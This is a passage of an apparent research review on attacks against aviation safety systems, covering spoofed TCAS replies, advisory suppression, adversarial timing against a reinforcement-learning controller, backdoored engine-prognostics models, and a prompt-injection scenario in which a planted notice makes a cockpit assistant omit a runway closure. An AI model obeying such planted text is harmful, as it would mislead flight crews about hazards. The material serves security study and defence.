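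The system uses the track to predict τ, the time until the two aircraft are closest. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula that amounts to τ = (r − m²/r) / v for approaching aircraft, where r is the distance between them, v is their closing speed and m is a distance margin of three nautical miles. At five nautical miles and a closing speed of 400 knots, τ is about 29 seconds, compared with 45 without the margin. The margin matters most for aircraft that are already near each other but closing slowly, because dividing distance by speed alone would give a large τ.

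TCAS compares τ with thresholds that depend on altitude and checks how close the aircraft will come. If the danger is great enough for a resolution advisory, TCAS projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to respond. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft, then the gentlest instruction in that direction that gives enough separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the aircraft is climbing and needs 400 feet of vertical separation. Slowing or stopping the climb would leave too little, but a descent at 1,500 feet per minute would leave enough, so TCAS advises that instead of a descent at 2,500. If both aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, one system chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb", which keeps the aircraft from moving in the same direction.

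### What an attacker can falsify

In 1981 the FAA decided to base collision avoidance on transponder signals that air traffic control already used. These signals have no authentication, so nothing in a reply proves who sent it. Adding authentication now would mean redesigning and recertifying the equipment. A system that rejected every reply it could not verify might also ignore a real aircraft.

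The attacker can report any altitude, because the reply contains it. Distance and direction are harder to falsify, since the target aircraft measures them. The false aircraft appears in the direction of the transmitter. If the attacker answers each query as it arrives, the false aircraft appears no closer than the transmitter. It then seems to approach only while the target aircraft flies towards the transmitter. Answering early could make it seem closer, but the attacker would have to predict precisely when each query will arrive. Smith and colleagues considered this unreliable and modelled an attacker who waits for the query.

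Aircraft also broadcast their positions through a system called ADS-B, which is unauthenticated too. But a collision avoidance system has to confirm a broadcast position with a direct query before using it, so false broadcasts alone should not produce an advisory.

These limits helped Smith and colleagues predict which flights are most exposed. An aircraft directly queries any neighbour within about 3.1 nautical miles, even one that isn't getting closer. A false approach has to last long enough to produce an advisory, which is easier when the attacker is further from the aircraft horizontally than vertically. They set the upper altitude limit at 13,306 feet, the height reached by a 45° sight line about 3.1 nautical miles long. They set the lower limit at 2,350 feet because they assumed that collision avoidance was not available below that height.

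### Six thousand simulated attacks

Smith and colleagues then attacked ACAS X in simulation, using the official code that comes with the standard. They fed it recorded tracks of 6,000 flights, 1,000 from each of six airports in Europe and the United States. For every flight, a search program tried many false aircraft and kept the one that caused the longest and most disruptive alerts.

ACAS X issued at least one resolution advisory in 44% of the flights. In 37% it called for a climb or descent, and in the rest it required levelling off at most. The table shows how often the attack produced an advisory in each phase of flight.

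| Phase of flight | All flights | Flights that started and ended between 2,350 and 13,306 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Descending | 67.8% | 85.9% |
| Level | 20.1% | 60.3% |
| Climbing | 30.4% | 84.6% |
| All phases | 44.0% | 78.9% |

Descending aircraft were the most exposed because they fly most directly towards an attacker on the ground, at a time when their pilots are busiest. The attack worked on 63% of flights at London Heathrow but only 19% at Washington Dulles, mainly because far fewer of the recorded tracks at Dulles passed through the exposed altitudes.

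On average, the advisories moved the aircraft 590 feet from its original path. This is probably a median, since the paper's figures for descending, level and climbing aircraft (579, 584 and 901 feet) are medians. In a holding stack, where aircraft circle at levels 1,000 feet apart, a deviation of that size could set off genuine advisories in the aircraft above or below. The longest advisory in a flight typically lasted 25 seconds. Real advisories last 33 seconds on average, according to Eurocontrol data that Smith and colleagues cite, so a crew could not recognise a false one by its length.

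An attacker could disrupt a flight this way but could not steer it. Nearby aircraft would respond to the manoeuvre with their own collision avoidance systems, and the attacker could not control their responses. Smith and colleagues think a mid-air collision is unlikely.

The success rates are probably somewhat higher than a real attacker would achieve. Each rate is based on the best attack the search found in repeated attempts on the same flight path, but an attacker at a real airport can't replay a flight. The simulated aircraft also followed the advice immediately, while real pilots need a few seconds to respond and may look outside or question it. The simulation included no controllers or other traffic, so the effects on a busy holding stack are only a reasonable guess.

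The simulation also left out radio reception, assuming that every false reply reached the collision avoidance system intact. Researchers deceived real TCAS equipment in a laboratory in 2024, which makes this assumption easier to accept, at least at short range. The 79% is therefore best read as how often the ACAS X logic would react if the false replies got through.

### The alerts near Reagan National Airport

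In March 2025, TCAS units in ordinary service gave crews false advisories on the approach to Washington's Reagan National Airport, though apparently nobody intended to deceive them. One crew, at about 1,200 feet, told controllers that "there was something diving straight onto us", according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025). FlightGlobal reports that some of the advisories were instructions to descend. An airliner and an Army helicopter had collided near the same airport a month earlier, killing 67 people.

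At a hearing on 27 March, Senator Ted Cruz attributed the false alerts to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing on 1 March in the same radio band as TCAS, although the FAA had warned them against using that band. Chris Rocheleau, the FAA's acting head, confirmed this. *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that the interference affected at least a dozen flights. Cruz called it inadvertent (Fortune, 2025).

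The Secret Service told FLYING that it had not tested any drone system in the region that day. On 14 April Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson (2025), the senior Democrats on two U.S. House committees, published a letter with more detail from an FAA briefing. The FAA had analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby Defense Department site. The FAA had approved the system for a particular band, with filters to protect neighbouring bands, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those limits. The Secret Service had also not told the FAA that it was switching the system on. According to the letter, airliners and Coast Guard aircraft received ten resolution advisories and abandoned three landings during the first week of March.

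The denial and the FAA's finding could both be true. The Secret Service denied testing on one particular day, while the letter refers to the system's "activation" and leaves open whether this was a test or a response to a suspected drone. The Department of Homeland Security opened an internal investigation, but its outcome is unclear. The FAA identified interference from a counter-drone system as the cause, but none of the official accounts explains how the interference came to look like an aircraft overhead.

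The episode showed, as the simulation could not, that transmissions from the ground can make TCAS units in service warn of aircraft that don't exist. Some crews abandoned their landings. At least one alert came well below the 2,350 feet that Smith and colleagues took as their lower limit. But the episode doesn't show how hard it would be to produce such alerts deliberately, or to control which manoeuvres they advise.

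False advisories can also make crews doubt genuine ones. In late March, a Delta crew leaving the same airport followed a correct advisory about Air Force jets, then asked the controller whether there had been "an actual aircraft" below them. The question may have been routine, but crews at that airport now had a reason to check whether an advisory was real.

### Tables, neural networks and their own errors

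TCAS's rules became so intertwined that a small change could have effects that engineers found hard to predict. To change ACAS X, they can have a computer recalculate its table. For vertical advice, the table describes an encounter by the height difference, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until they lose horizontal separation. Engineers set a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The computer then works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest. For each situation s and each possible advisory a, it calculates

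Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

R is the immediate reward, which is negative for a penalty. P is the probability that the situation becomes s′, allowing for slow pilots and unexpected movements by the other aircraft. The last term is the value of the best advisory available in s′, and the sum covers every possible s′. In flight, ACAS X looks up the value of each advisory in the current situation and gives the one with the highest value. Because the track is uncertain, it averages the values over several situations the aircraft might be in.

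Some of the resulting advice is correct even though it looks wrong. Katz and colleagues show a region of the table where a collision is imminent and ACAS X gives no advisory, because neither climbing nor descending would help any more. In a second region, the other aircraft is still some distance away at nearly the same height, and it is better to wait until it is clear whether that aircraft will pass above or below. An engineer therefore can't find errors just by looking for surprising advice.

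ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones, also advises turns. That part of its logic describes an encounter with seven variables. With ten values for each, the table would cover ten million situations, so researchers compressed it into neural networks. A small error in a network does little harm where two advisories have almost the same value, since either would be acceptable. An error large enough to rank a bad advisory first is dangerous, and ordinary tests could miss it because they try only some of the possible inputs.

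A verification program either proves that a network satisfies a stated property for every input in a chosen range or finds an input that violates it. Katz and colleagues give the example that when both aircraft are flying level and the other one is below, the advice should always be upward. *Reluplex* (2017), an early work on such programs, tested prototype ACAS Xu networks and found a violation in one of them. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network should have either declared the aircraft clear of conflict or kept advising the weak left turn, but for at least one input it did neither.

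A violation of this kind is a design error, which engineers can correct by retraining the network. An aircraft could encounter it even with accurate data and no attacker. The false aircraft in Smith and colleagues' simulation did not exploit such an error, and a network that satisfied every property would still respond to them.

An attacker who knew of a design error could try to create the situation that triggers it. This would be difficult with false replies, because the attacker has little control over the false aircraft's distance and direction, and the ACAS Xu turn logic depends on both.

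### Choosing the moment to interfere

The ACAS Xu networks copy values that engineers calculated, whereas a reinforcement learning model learns its own way to resolve conflicts by trying actions in a simulator and receiving rewards. In *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained such a model to fly one aircraft through crossing traffic and then attacked it. They describe their study as the first of adversarial attacks on this kind of controller.

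The simulated airspace was two-dimensional and contained between three and 25 other aircraft, all flying straight routes at constant speed. At each step the agent observed 20 numbers: the position and velocity of the three nearest aircraft, its own position, velocity, speed and heading, and the location of its destination. It could turn left, turn right or go straight, while speeding up, slowing down or holding its speed. It gained one point for reaching its destination and lost one point for a collision, half a point for coming too close to another aircraft, and a tiny amount for every step.

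The agent used one neural network to estimate how much each action would help it reach its destination and another to estimate how safe the action was. It took the action with the highest combined estimate unless the safety estimate was too low. It collided in 2% of 500 tests with ten routes and no attack. A conventional agent, with one network and a view of all the traffic, collided in 15%. The two-network agent took about 50% longer to reach its destination.

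Wang and colleagues attacked the 20 numbers with the fast gradient sign method. Their white-box attacker could aim at either safety or progress. To decide when to interfere, the attacker converted the estimated values of the nine actions into shares that add up to one:

share of action a = exp(Q(x, a)) / Σ exp(Q(x, b)),

where x is the current observation and the sum covers all the actions b. The difference between the largest and smallest share, p, measures how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst. The attacker interfered only when p was above a threshold.

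Suppose there are only three actions, with safety values of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08. Their shares are almost equal and p is less than 0.01, so the attacker gains little by changing the choice. If the values are instead 0.2, −0.3 and −0.9, p is 0.34. One action is clearly safer than the others, which is when a wrong choice does the most damage.

With this timing, attacking a quarter of the steps caused as many collisions as attacking all of them. Random timing was much less efficient. An attacker who tried to slow the aircraft's progress at randomly chosen moments had to attack half the steps before the average journey grew noticeably longer.

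The timing of an attack matters because each action changes the situation the next one must deal with. When TCAS advises a descent at 1,500 feet per minute, the pilot needs about five seconds to begin, and the descent then takes 16 seconds to produce 400 feet of separation. If an attack withholds the right advice for ten seconds, starting a minute before the aircraft are closest, 50 seconds remain and the crew can still recover. If it starts 25 seconds before, only 15 remain, which is enough for about 250 feet after the pilot's delay. Well-timed interference also requires fewer altered inputs, so a monitor has less to detect. In the taxiing experiment by Julian and colleagues, too, a constant push failed but a sequence of different pushes succeeded.

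Wang and colleagues compared four agents, and the timed attack had a large effect only on the one that performed best without an attacker. The attacker could use that agent's accurate safety estimates to tell when the aircraft was in danger, whereas less accurate estimates were a poorer guide. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers should make such models explainable but prevent attackers from accessing their inner workings.

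Attacks on safety hardly changed how long the aircraft took to arrive, so an operator who watched for delays would not have noticed them. Attacks on progress, however, also caused more collisions, probably because the aircraft spent longer in traffic. This weakens Wang and colleagues' claim that each attack affects only its chosen target.

The study is better evidence about timing than about danger to real traffic. The attacker directly changed the agent's inputs, including the aircraft's own position and destination, which false transponder replies could not change. The other aircraft never moved out of the way, and there was no controller or independent collision avoidance system to catch mistakes.

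More recently, Panda and Guo (2025) studied the problem in three dimensions. In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, they trained a simulated drone to reach its destination while avoiding a moving obstacle, which could be another drone, and tested it with four obstacles. The drone receives the obstacle's position and velocity from ADS-B. Unlike an airliner's collision avoidance system, the model as they describe it has no direct query to confirm the broadcast, so the drone could act on a false position without checking it.

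Panda and Guo tested spoofing and a white-box attack that takes repeated gradient steps, and they increased the strength of the interference over time. They were concerned that an agent trained to withstand disturbances of one fixed size may fail when the size changes. Under attack, a drone that switched between several specially trained policies had shorter flights and fewer conflicts than drones trained with existing robust methods. The study compared defences in simulation, against an attacker who knew the model, so it does not show how often an outsider with a transmitter would succeed.

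## Corrupted training data, flight data and messages

Painted patterns and false transponder replies have to reach an aircraft's sensors at the right moment. An attacker can also start months earlier by altering the examples that engineers use to train a model, the files that airlines load before departure, or the text that an assistant reads. Some of these attacks change the model, while others feed it false information.

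### How a backdoor gets through testing

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, sorts them by aim. Indiscriminate poisoning increases a model's errors overall, and targeted poisoning makes the model fail on particular inputs. A backdoor makes the model fail whenever the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Ordinary accuracy tests can reveal indiscriminate poisoning but are likely to miss the other two.

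Suppose an attacker wants a traffic detector to miss any aircraft that carries a certain marking. The attacker gains access to the training images, adds the marking to some pictures of aircraft, and labels those pictures as empty sky. The engineers then train the model as usual. It learns to detect aircraft because most of the images show unmarked aircraft with correct labels, but it also learns from the altered images to treat the marking as a sign of empty sky.

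The simple detector from the runway example shows why tests miss this. Let t be 1 if the marking is in the image and 0 if it isn't, and let the score be w·x + v·t. In clean images t is 0, so v has no effect. Training can therefore set v to whatever value fits the altered images. If an aircraft normally scores 3 and the detector reports anything above 0, a v of −6 lowers the score of a marked aircraft to −3, and the detector doesn't report it. Engineers could test 10,000 clean images without v changing any result. A deep network has no separate input for the marking, but it has enough parameters to learn an equivalent rule.

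The attacker may not need many altered images, because nothing in the clean ones contradicts the false rule. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) cites BadNets, an early experiment in which a small number of poisoned examples was enough to plant a backdoor.

Someone who checks the data by hand could still discover the attack from the wrong labels. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, warns of backdoors that leave the labels correct. For example, an attacker could add the marking only to pictures that really show empty sky.

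The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, consider it impossible in practice to test for every trigger. A trigger could be a square of 4 by 4 pixels, each black or white, somewhere in an image 1,024 pixels square. There are 65,536 such patterns and about a million places to put each one, so testing them all on one scene would take about 68 billion images. Triggers can also be larger, coloured or almost invisible.

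The attacker still has to get the trigger in front of the camera, and distance limits a trigger as much as it limits a patch. A backdoor lets the attacker choose the pattern, but the pattern must be large enough for the camera to resolve at that distance.

### Ways into the training data

An air force that trains a model on public images may include examples that an adversary planted. If analysts retrain the model with pictures from recent missions, the adversary can also influence those pictures through camouflage and decoys, without breaking into any computer. The National Academies add that an adversary could alter the test data too, so that engineers never check the situations that matter most.

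They are more sceptical about attacks that need unrestricted access to a model, which they think the Air Force's existing protections make impractical. They also expect that, in many cases, ordinary software and network weaknesses will matter more than attacks specific to AI. This scepticism applies less to poisoning, because the attacker needs access to the data, some of which may come from outside the Air Force. The same review found that the effect of such attacks on people working with AI "has not been well understood".

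In civil aviation, the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) distinguishes four threats, including data poisoning in the usual sense and bias introduction. Bias introduction is similar to data poisoning but narrower, adding an unwanted bias to the output without manipulating the whole model. An example would be a landing system that works normally except that it places every runway slightly too far away.

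The association, which represents American manufacturers, uses "model logic threat" to mean extraction, in which an attacker copies a model from a deployed system and studies it to influence later training. Model bypassing means creating conditions in which the system doesn't use the model. If a landing aid switched to a simpler mode whenever its camera image was poor, an attacker could bypass the model by spoiling the image. Protecting only the training data would not prevent extraction or bypassing.

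### Hiding a fault in an engine

Among aviation uses of machine learning, researchers have tested poisoning most directly on maintenance prediction. Their usual data set is C-MAPSS, which contains records from 21 sensors on turbofan engines that NASA simulated running until they failed. A trained model estimates an engine's remaining useful life from its recent measurements.

Airlines have a reason to train such models together by federated learning, since each sees only some engine failures and may not want to show its records to competitors. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) simulates four operators training a joint model this way, as Li and colleagues did for runway detection. A compromised operator trained its copy of the model to hide a fault whenever a certain pattern appeared in the sensor values.

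When the central server simply averaged the operators' parameter updates, the backdoor worked in 94.9% of attempts, and the joint model's accuracy on clean data did not change measurably. That success rate applies to the part of the model that identifies faults and doesn't measure how much an attacker could change the predicted remaining life. A cruder attack, in which the compromised operator greatly exaggerated its update, raised the typical error in predicted life to about 84 cycles, which is large enough that routine testing would catch it.

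Krum worked much better. With this method, the server keeps the update most similar to the others instead of averaging them all, which cut the backdoor's success to about a tenth. Of the four methods tested, only Krum withstood two colluding operators. Mitra and colleagues caution that Krum would probably fail against an attacker who concentrated the poison in a few well-chosen layers of the network.

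### False sensor readings and predicted engine life

An attacker can also falsify a model's inputs without changing the model. In *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning* (Mode, Calyam and Hoque, 2019), the attacker changed three of the 21 sensor readings on 37 simulated engines. The change was either a constant 0.02% or varied between 0.01% and 0.05%. The attack began after 130 operating cycles, which the researchers treat as hours, and lasted either 20 hours or until the engine failed.

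The table shows the root-mean-square error in predicted life, in hours, for the most and least affected of the three models. This measure gives extra weight to large errors.

| Model | No attack | Constant change, 20 hours | Varying change, 20 hours | Constant change, until failure | Varying change, until failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 7.5 | 31.5 | 46.9 | 85.1 | 139.2 |
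| Gated recurrent network | 5.4 | 17.6 | 19.3 | 35.4 | 43.8 |

For one engine, the recurrent network's prediction of remaining life jumped to around 200 hours while the true figure was falling below 100. Even the 20-hour attack distorted predictions for more than 45 hours, because the model's input includes a long run of past measurements, and the false ones remain there after the attack ends.

These models seem unusually fragile. Real temperature sensors are commonly off by more than 0.05%, so a model this sensitive would make large errors in service even without an attacker. Developers would have to make it more tolerant before an airline could use it, and an attacker would then need larger changes. A sudden jump in predicted life might also look suspicious, since an engine doesn't regain life between overhauls. Mode and colleagues expected someone to investigate the convolutional network's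 largest jumps.

Two of the researchers, Mode and Hoque (2020), followed this with calculated changes in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, using the fast gradient sign method and a version that repeats the step many times. For one engine, the predicted life fell from 132 hours to 97 with the single step and to 78 with the repeated steps. Repeated-step changes calculated for the convolutional network also raised the recurrent network's error from 5.8 hours to 24.1. An attacker might therefore not need the airline's own model, although both networks were trained on the same data, which an outsider would not normally have.

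If the software underestimates an engine's remaining life, the airline sends a healthy engine to the workshop and loses money and flying time. Mechanics will probably find nothing wrong and may begin to question the software. An overestimate is more dangerous because it gives nobody a reason to inspect the engine. In the worst case, the airline postpones maintenance and the engine fails in flight. The patches that hid parked aircraft also gave nobody a reason to look.

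Airlines have other protections against false predictions. They replace the most critical rotating parts after a fixed number of flights, whatever the software predicts, and crews can see many developing faults on the engine instruments. A false prediction would therefore remove one of several warnings. The experiments measured only errors in predicted life, not how those errors would affect a mechanic's decision.

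### Correct calculations from false flight data

Almost every flight depends on data from the ground, including navigation databases, performance figures, charts and new software. Eliran Almong, head of the aviation security firm Cyviation, argues in Help Net Security's *Aviation cyber risk sits on the ground* that most operators cannot verify the integrity and origin of this data when they load it, or reconstruct afterwards what they loaded. His company sells monitoring for such problems, so he has an interest in describing them as serious. He also says no airline has yet suffered a material loss from a cyber attack on an aircraft.

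False flight data can cause a wrong answer even when the software has no flaw. At takeoff, lift has to match the aircraft's weight, and lift grows with the square of speed, so the required speed is proportional to the square root of the weight. If someone lowers the stored weight by 10%, the calculated speed is about 5% too low, and an aircraft that should raise its nose at 150 knots would do so at 142. The software might also choose too little thrust, because airlines reduce engine wear by using less than full thrust when an aircraft is light.

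Such errors also happen by accident. In 2009 an Emirates Airbus struck its tail on the runway at Melbourne after the crew calculated takeoff performance using a weight 100 tonnes too low.

A runway overrun warning system would have the same problem, whether it used a neural network or written rules. If the stored runway is 300 metres longer than the real one, a landing that will run 200 metres past the end appears to have 100 metres to spare, and the system gives no warning. As with a false transponder reply, the input looks ordinary, so someone has to compare it with an independent source to find the error.

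### The Boeing 737 demonstration

In August 2026, researchers from the University of California San Diego and Oberlin College showed that a small hardware device could change such values on a Boeing 737. Ryan (2026) reports in *Researchers Demonstrate 60-Second 737 Avionics Attack* that the attacker needs technical knowledge, advance planning and about a minute of physical access to the aircraft on the ground. The researchers tested the attack on a bench built from real 737 components and software. The avionics they targeted were conventional and used no machine learning.

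The device altered the flight plan and the values used for weight, balance and takeoff calculations. It also hid some signs of these changes on the pilots' display. This is more serious than a simple data error because a crew who checked that display could see the values they expected. Some correct information would remain on other displays, and pilots could override changes to the autopilot by flying manually. A false takeoff speed is harder to correct because the crew may not discover it until the aircraft is near the end of the runway.

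The researchers first told Boeing about the weakness in 2020 and later demonstrated the attack in a Boeing laboratory. They say the weakness affects the 737 Next Generation and MAX, which make up more than 95% of the active 737 fleet. Boeing replied that protections in the aircraft's design and operating environment make a real attack much harder and less risky for the aircraft's users. Boeing didn't explain in its published reply which protections would stop the device. Ryan's report includes no response from a regulator.

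Boeing and the researchers may disagree mainly about access. The bench test is good evidence of what the device can do once installed, but it can't show how often a stranger or a dishonest employee could spend an undisturbed minute at a parked airliner. Patringenaru (2026), writing for the university in *Hardware implant exposes new risk in aircraft electronics*, says the industry has not typically treated physical access as a cybersecurity risk. If airports already control access well, the remaining risk is small, though an insider could still get past those controls.

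### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

A cockpit or controller's assistant built on a large language model gives attackers another method, because it may treat text from outside as a command. Suppose a crew asks the assistant to summarise the official notices for their destination. The software fetches the notices and combines them with the developer's instructions and the crew's question in a single stream of text. One notice contains a sentence telling the assistant to leave out a runway closure. The model is trained to follow instructions and cannot reliably tell which parts of the text have authority, so it may give the crew a fluent summary that omits the closure.

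A pilot who read the original notice would spot the odd sentence immediately, but the assistant is meant to spare the crew from reading it. The harm also depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that only summarises can mislead its users, but if it can send messages or load a route, it could act before anyone checks.

Attackers would find maintenance notes and incident reports easier to reach than official notices, because many people can write notes and reports, whereas altering a notice would require access to an official publishing system. Text messages between controllers and pilots are another possible route because their authentication is weak. *Sliding into the Flight Deck's DMs* (Ziazi, Aleem and colleagues, 2026) describes practical attacks on these messages.

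In the nearest aviation experiment, *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) found that text planted in a retrieved document could change a language-model agent's maintenance decisions about simulated engines. The drone in the *CHAI* study, which chose a crowded roof because of a written sign, had a similar weakness. None of the experiments discussed here tested hidden instructions on an assistant for pilots or controllers. The risk to such assistants is therefore inferred from other fields, but the inference is fairly strong because it relies on a general property of language models, not on anything specific to office software.

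### Language models as controllers

Language models also make serious mistakes in air traffic control when nobody attacks them. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) transcribed the radio exchanges of a small Cessna on a sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. They gave the pilot's 36 transmissions, one at a time, to nine models playing the controller, with five sets of instructions that ranged from a brief description of the role to a long list of rules.

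Another language model then scored a selection of the replies from 1 to 5. The average was about 4.1 for handling callsigns and for brevity, but only 2.1 for operational correctness. Even the best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 2.86 for correctness. The models sounded like controllers but often gave the wrong instruction, which is dangerous because listeners tend to pay less attention to errors when the speaker sounds competent.

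The scores are biased in both directions. The judge saw only the replies that most resembled the real controller's, which raises the models' scores. But a human expert who rated 180 of the same replies was more lenient, giving 3.8 for correctness where the judge had given 2.9. Both rated correctness lowest, though the expert could see the judge's scores, so the two ratings weren't independent.

The longest set of rules made the models worse. Some began to answer "Roger" when the pilot needed a real instruction, and each of these answers made the next one more likely. In one case, a model failed to end radar service and pass the aircraft to the next controller. When Ghazanfari and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with the real controller's, it handled the same moment correctly. But after the real replies mentioned wind and air pressure, models began to give this information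 too, with made-up numbers.

These results come from one flight, and the pilot's words were scripted, so the pilot couldn't question a strange instruction as a real one would. The models also had no live view of the traffic, which controllers need. Newer models with radar data might do considerably better. For now, Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend keeping language models outside the control loop and using them to draft routine transmissions, support training or screen recordings.

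The study included no attacker, but its results suggest how a hidden instruction could have a lasting effect. A model's early replies shaped its later ones even when the pilot's words stayed the same. If a false message changed one reply, the error could remain in the conversation and influence the next reply without another false message. Nobody has tested this in the study's setting, and a controller who noticed the first error could delete it from the record before it affected later replies.

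## Shutting decision support down

Most of the attacks described so far lead people to act on a wrong answer. An attacker can also leave them with no answer, or with one they have learned to ignore. To do this, the attacker can remove an input the system needs, switch the system into a more limited mode, give it more work than it can finish in time, or make it so unreliable that its users turn it off. These methods can overlap, since the same radio interference may take away an aircraft's satellite position and set off false warnings.

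Evidence on mode changes comes from laboratory tests of TCAS, and evidence on lost inputs and lost trust comes from thousands of flights near war zones. All of this evidence involves conventional equipment, and only the work on overload concerns machine-learning models.

### Changing the mode of TCAS

TCAS has seven sensitivity levels and normally selects one based on the aircraft's altitude. At level 1 it does nothing. At level 2 it shows traffic and gives traffic warnings, but it issues resolution advisories only at level 3 and above. Higher levels protect a larger space around the aircraft. Below about 1,000 feet, TCAS drops to level 2 automatically. Ground stations can also lower the level by radio, and many TCAS units don't verify who sent the command. Someone who imitates a ground station can therefore turn off resolution advisories on these aircraft at any altitude.

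In *On a Collision Course*, Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024) tested this weakness, and the false aircraft described earlier, on a real TCAS installation. They used certified Garmin units and put the antennas in a shielded enclosure so that no signal could escape. A simulator supplied the altitude and speed of an imaginary flight, while a camera recorded the traffic display. Their attack equipment was commercially available and cost about $10,000.

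Suppressing the advisories was the easier attack. Every command took effect as soon as the unit received it, which the researchers confirmed by reading back the level the unit reported. Longo and colleagues state in their slides that the crew can restore the advisories only by switching the power off and on again. They call this a complete loss of collision avoidance, which is slightly too strong, because the crew would still see traffic and hear traffic warnings, and the other aircraft's TCAS could still issue climb or descend advisories to its own pilots. The attack also does no harm until a real conflict arises.

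A false aircraft has an immediate effect but is harder to produce. Smith and colleagues assumed in their simulation that it could appear no closer than the attacker's transmitter. Longo and colleagues got around this limit by replying faster than a real transponder. TCAS allows for a transponder's fixed delay before replying, and the attack equipment needed 28 microseconds less. A signal can travel 4.2 km and back in that time, so the false aircraft could appear up to 4.2 km closer than the transmitter.

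In 25 runs, a false aircraft started 12 nautical miles away and approached at 100 knots. Its displayed distance was typically off by about 125 metres. TCAS gave a traffic warning at roughly 1,500 metres and a resolution advisory at roughly 800 metres. A faster approach would have triggered both sooner, because TCAS reacts to the time remaining before the closest approach. In another 200 runs, the false aircraft was stationary and started very close, and the resolution advisory took up to 20 seconds to appear.

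From these timings, Longo and colleagues calculated an 80% chance of causing an advisory on an airliner flying at 950 km/h, which covers 4.2 km in 16 seconds. Nobody has tested this in flight. The example is also odd, because an airliner at that speed is usually about ten kilometres up, too high to come within 4.2 km of a transmitter on the ground. An airliner approaching an airport at 260 km/h would take almost a minute to cover the same distance, giving the attacker more time. But the laboratory had no other radio traffic, whereas a real attacker would have to pick out one aircraft's queries among many and know precisely where that aircraft was.

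The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory on both weaknesses, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, in January 2025. The severity scores in the table run from 0 to 10 and come from two versions of the standard scale.

| | False aircraft | Suppressed advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment affected | TCAS II, version 7.1 and earlier | The same versions, if the transponder follows a standard older than DO-181F |
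| Severity, older scale | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| Severity, newer scale | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Remedy | None available | A transponder that meets DO-181F, or a change to ACAS X |

Version 7.1 is the current worldwide standard, so the first weakness affects nearly every airliner with TCAS. ACAS X avoids the second weakness because its calculations don't depend on the sensitivity level. CISA describes both attacks as highly complex but scores the complexity of suppression as low, and the low score fits the laboratory results better.

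CISA also considers either attack unlikely outside a laboratory. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) argues that the false alerts near Reagan National Airport on 1 March 2025 were such an attack. The researchers analysed 110 messages that eight aircraft broadcast automatically during their advisories, over about three hours. Every message described an intruder with an old type of transponder, and 106 gave its altitude as 2,300 feet. A real aircraft is unlikely to have stayed at one height near a busy approach for three hours without anyone seeing it. The researchers also reproduced a simple attack of this kind with real transponders and made a target appear 1.9 km closer than it was.

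This is the best available explanation of how the interference looked like an aircraft overhead, but it doesn't show that anyone caused the interference on purpose. The FAA traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system, as Longo and colleagues acknowledge. If that system produced such replies by accident, they would have left the same traces as replies from a hostile transmitter. There is no comparable case of suppressed advisories outside a laboratory.

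### Making a vision model too slow

A camera system that correctly detects every aircraft is still useless if it reports them too late. Many object detectors generate a large number of boxes around possible objects, then compare the boxes in pairs to remove duplicates. For n boxes this takes up to n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is about 5,000 for 100 boxes and 50 million for 10,000. An attacker who makes the model generate thousands of worthless boxes can therefore slow it down without hiding any aircraft.

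In *Phantom Sponges* (2023), Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues calculated a single pattern of pixel changes that slowed learned detectors on many different images, while the detectors still found the real objects. They used digitally altered road scenes and ordinary computers, so the experiment does not show how a traffic detector on certified avionics hardware would behave.

The harm depends on how the software handles pictures it can't process in time. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second and an attack slows the detector to one a second. If the software processes every picture in order, then after ten seconds it has reached only the tenth of 100, and its output is nine seconds old. Two aircraft closing at 400 knots come almost two kilometres closer in that time. If the software skips to the newest picture, its output stays about one second old, and the aircraft come about 200 metres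 closer in that time.

Engineers can also limit the number of boxes or the time allowed for each picture, but the model may then discard the box around the real aircraft along with the false ones, or run out of time and report nothing. A monitor that switches off a slow model prevents late answers, but it also lets an attacker disable the model by slowing it down.

### How often aircraft lose satellite navigation

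Airliners lose an input in flight every day because of GNSS interference. IATA, the global airline trade association, collects flight data from more than 300 operators. According to its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026), GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights rose from 28.1 in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024, and the provisional figure for 2025 is 57.1. One flight may account for several losses.

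The rate has almost levelled off, but it is a poor measure of spoofing because a receiver that accepts a false signal may not register a loss at all. IATA is still developing a separate measure for spoofing. Incident reports to IATA suggest that spoofing has grown much faster than jamming. Between 2023 and 2025, reports of jamming rose by 67% and reports of spoofing by 193%, according to Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*. Part of the rise in spoofing reports may come from crews learning to recognise and report it.

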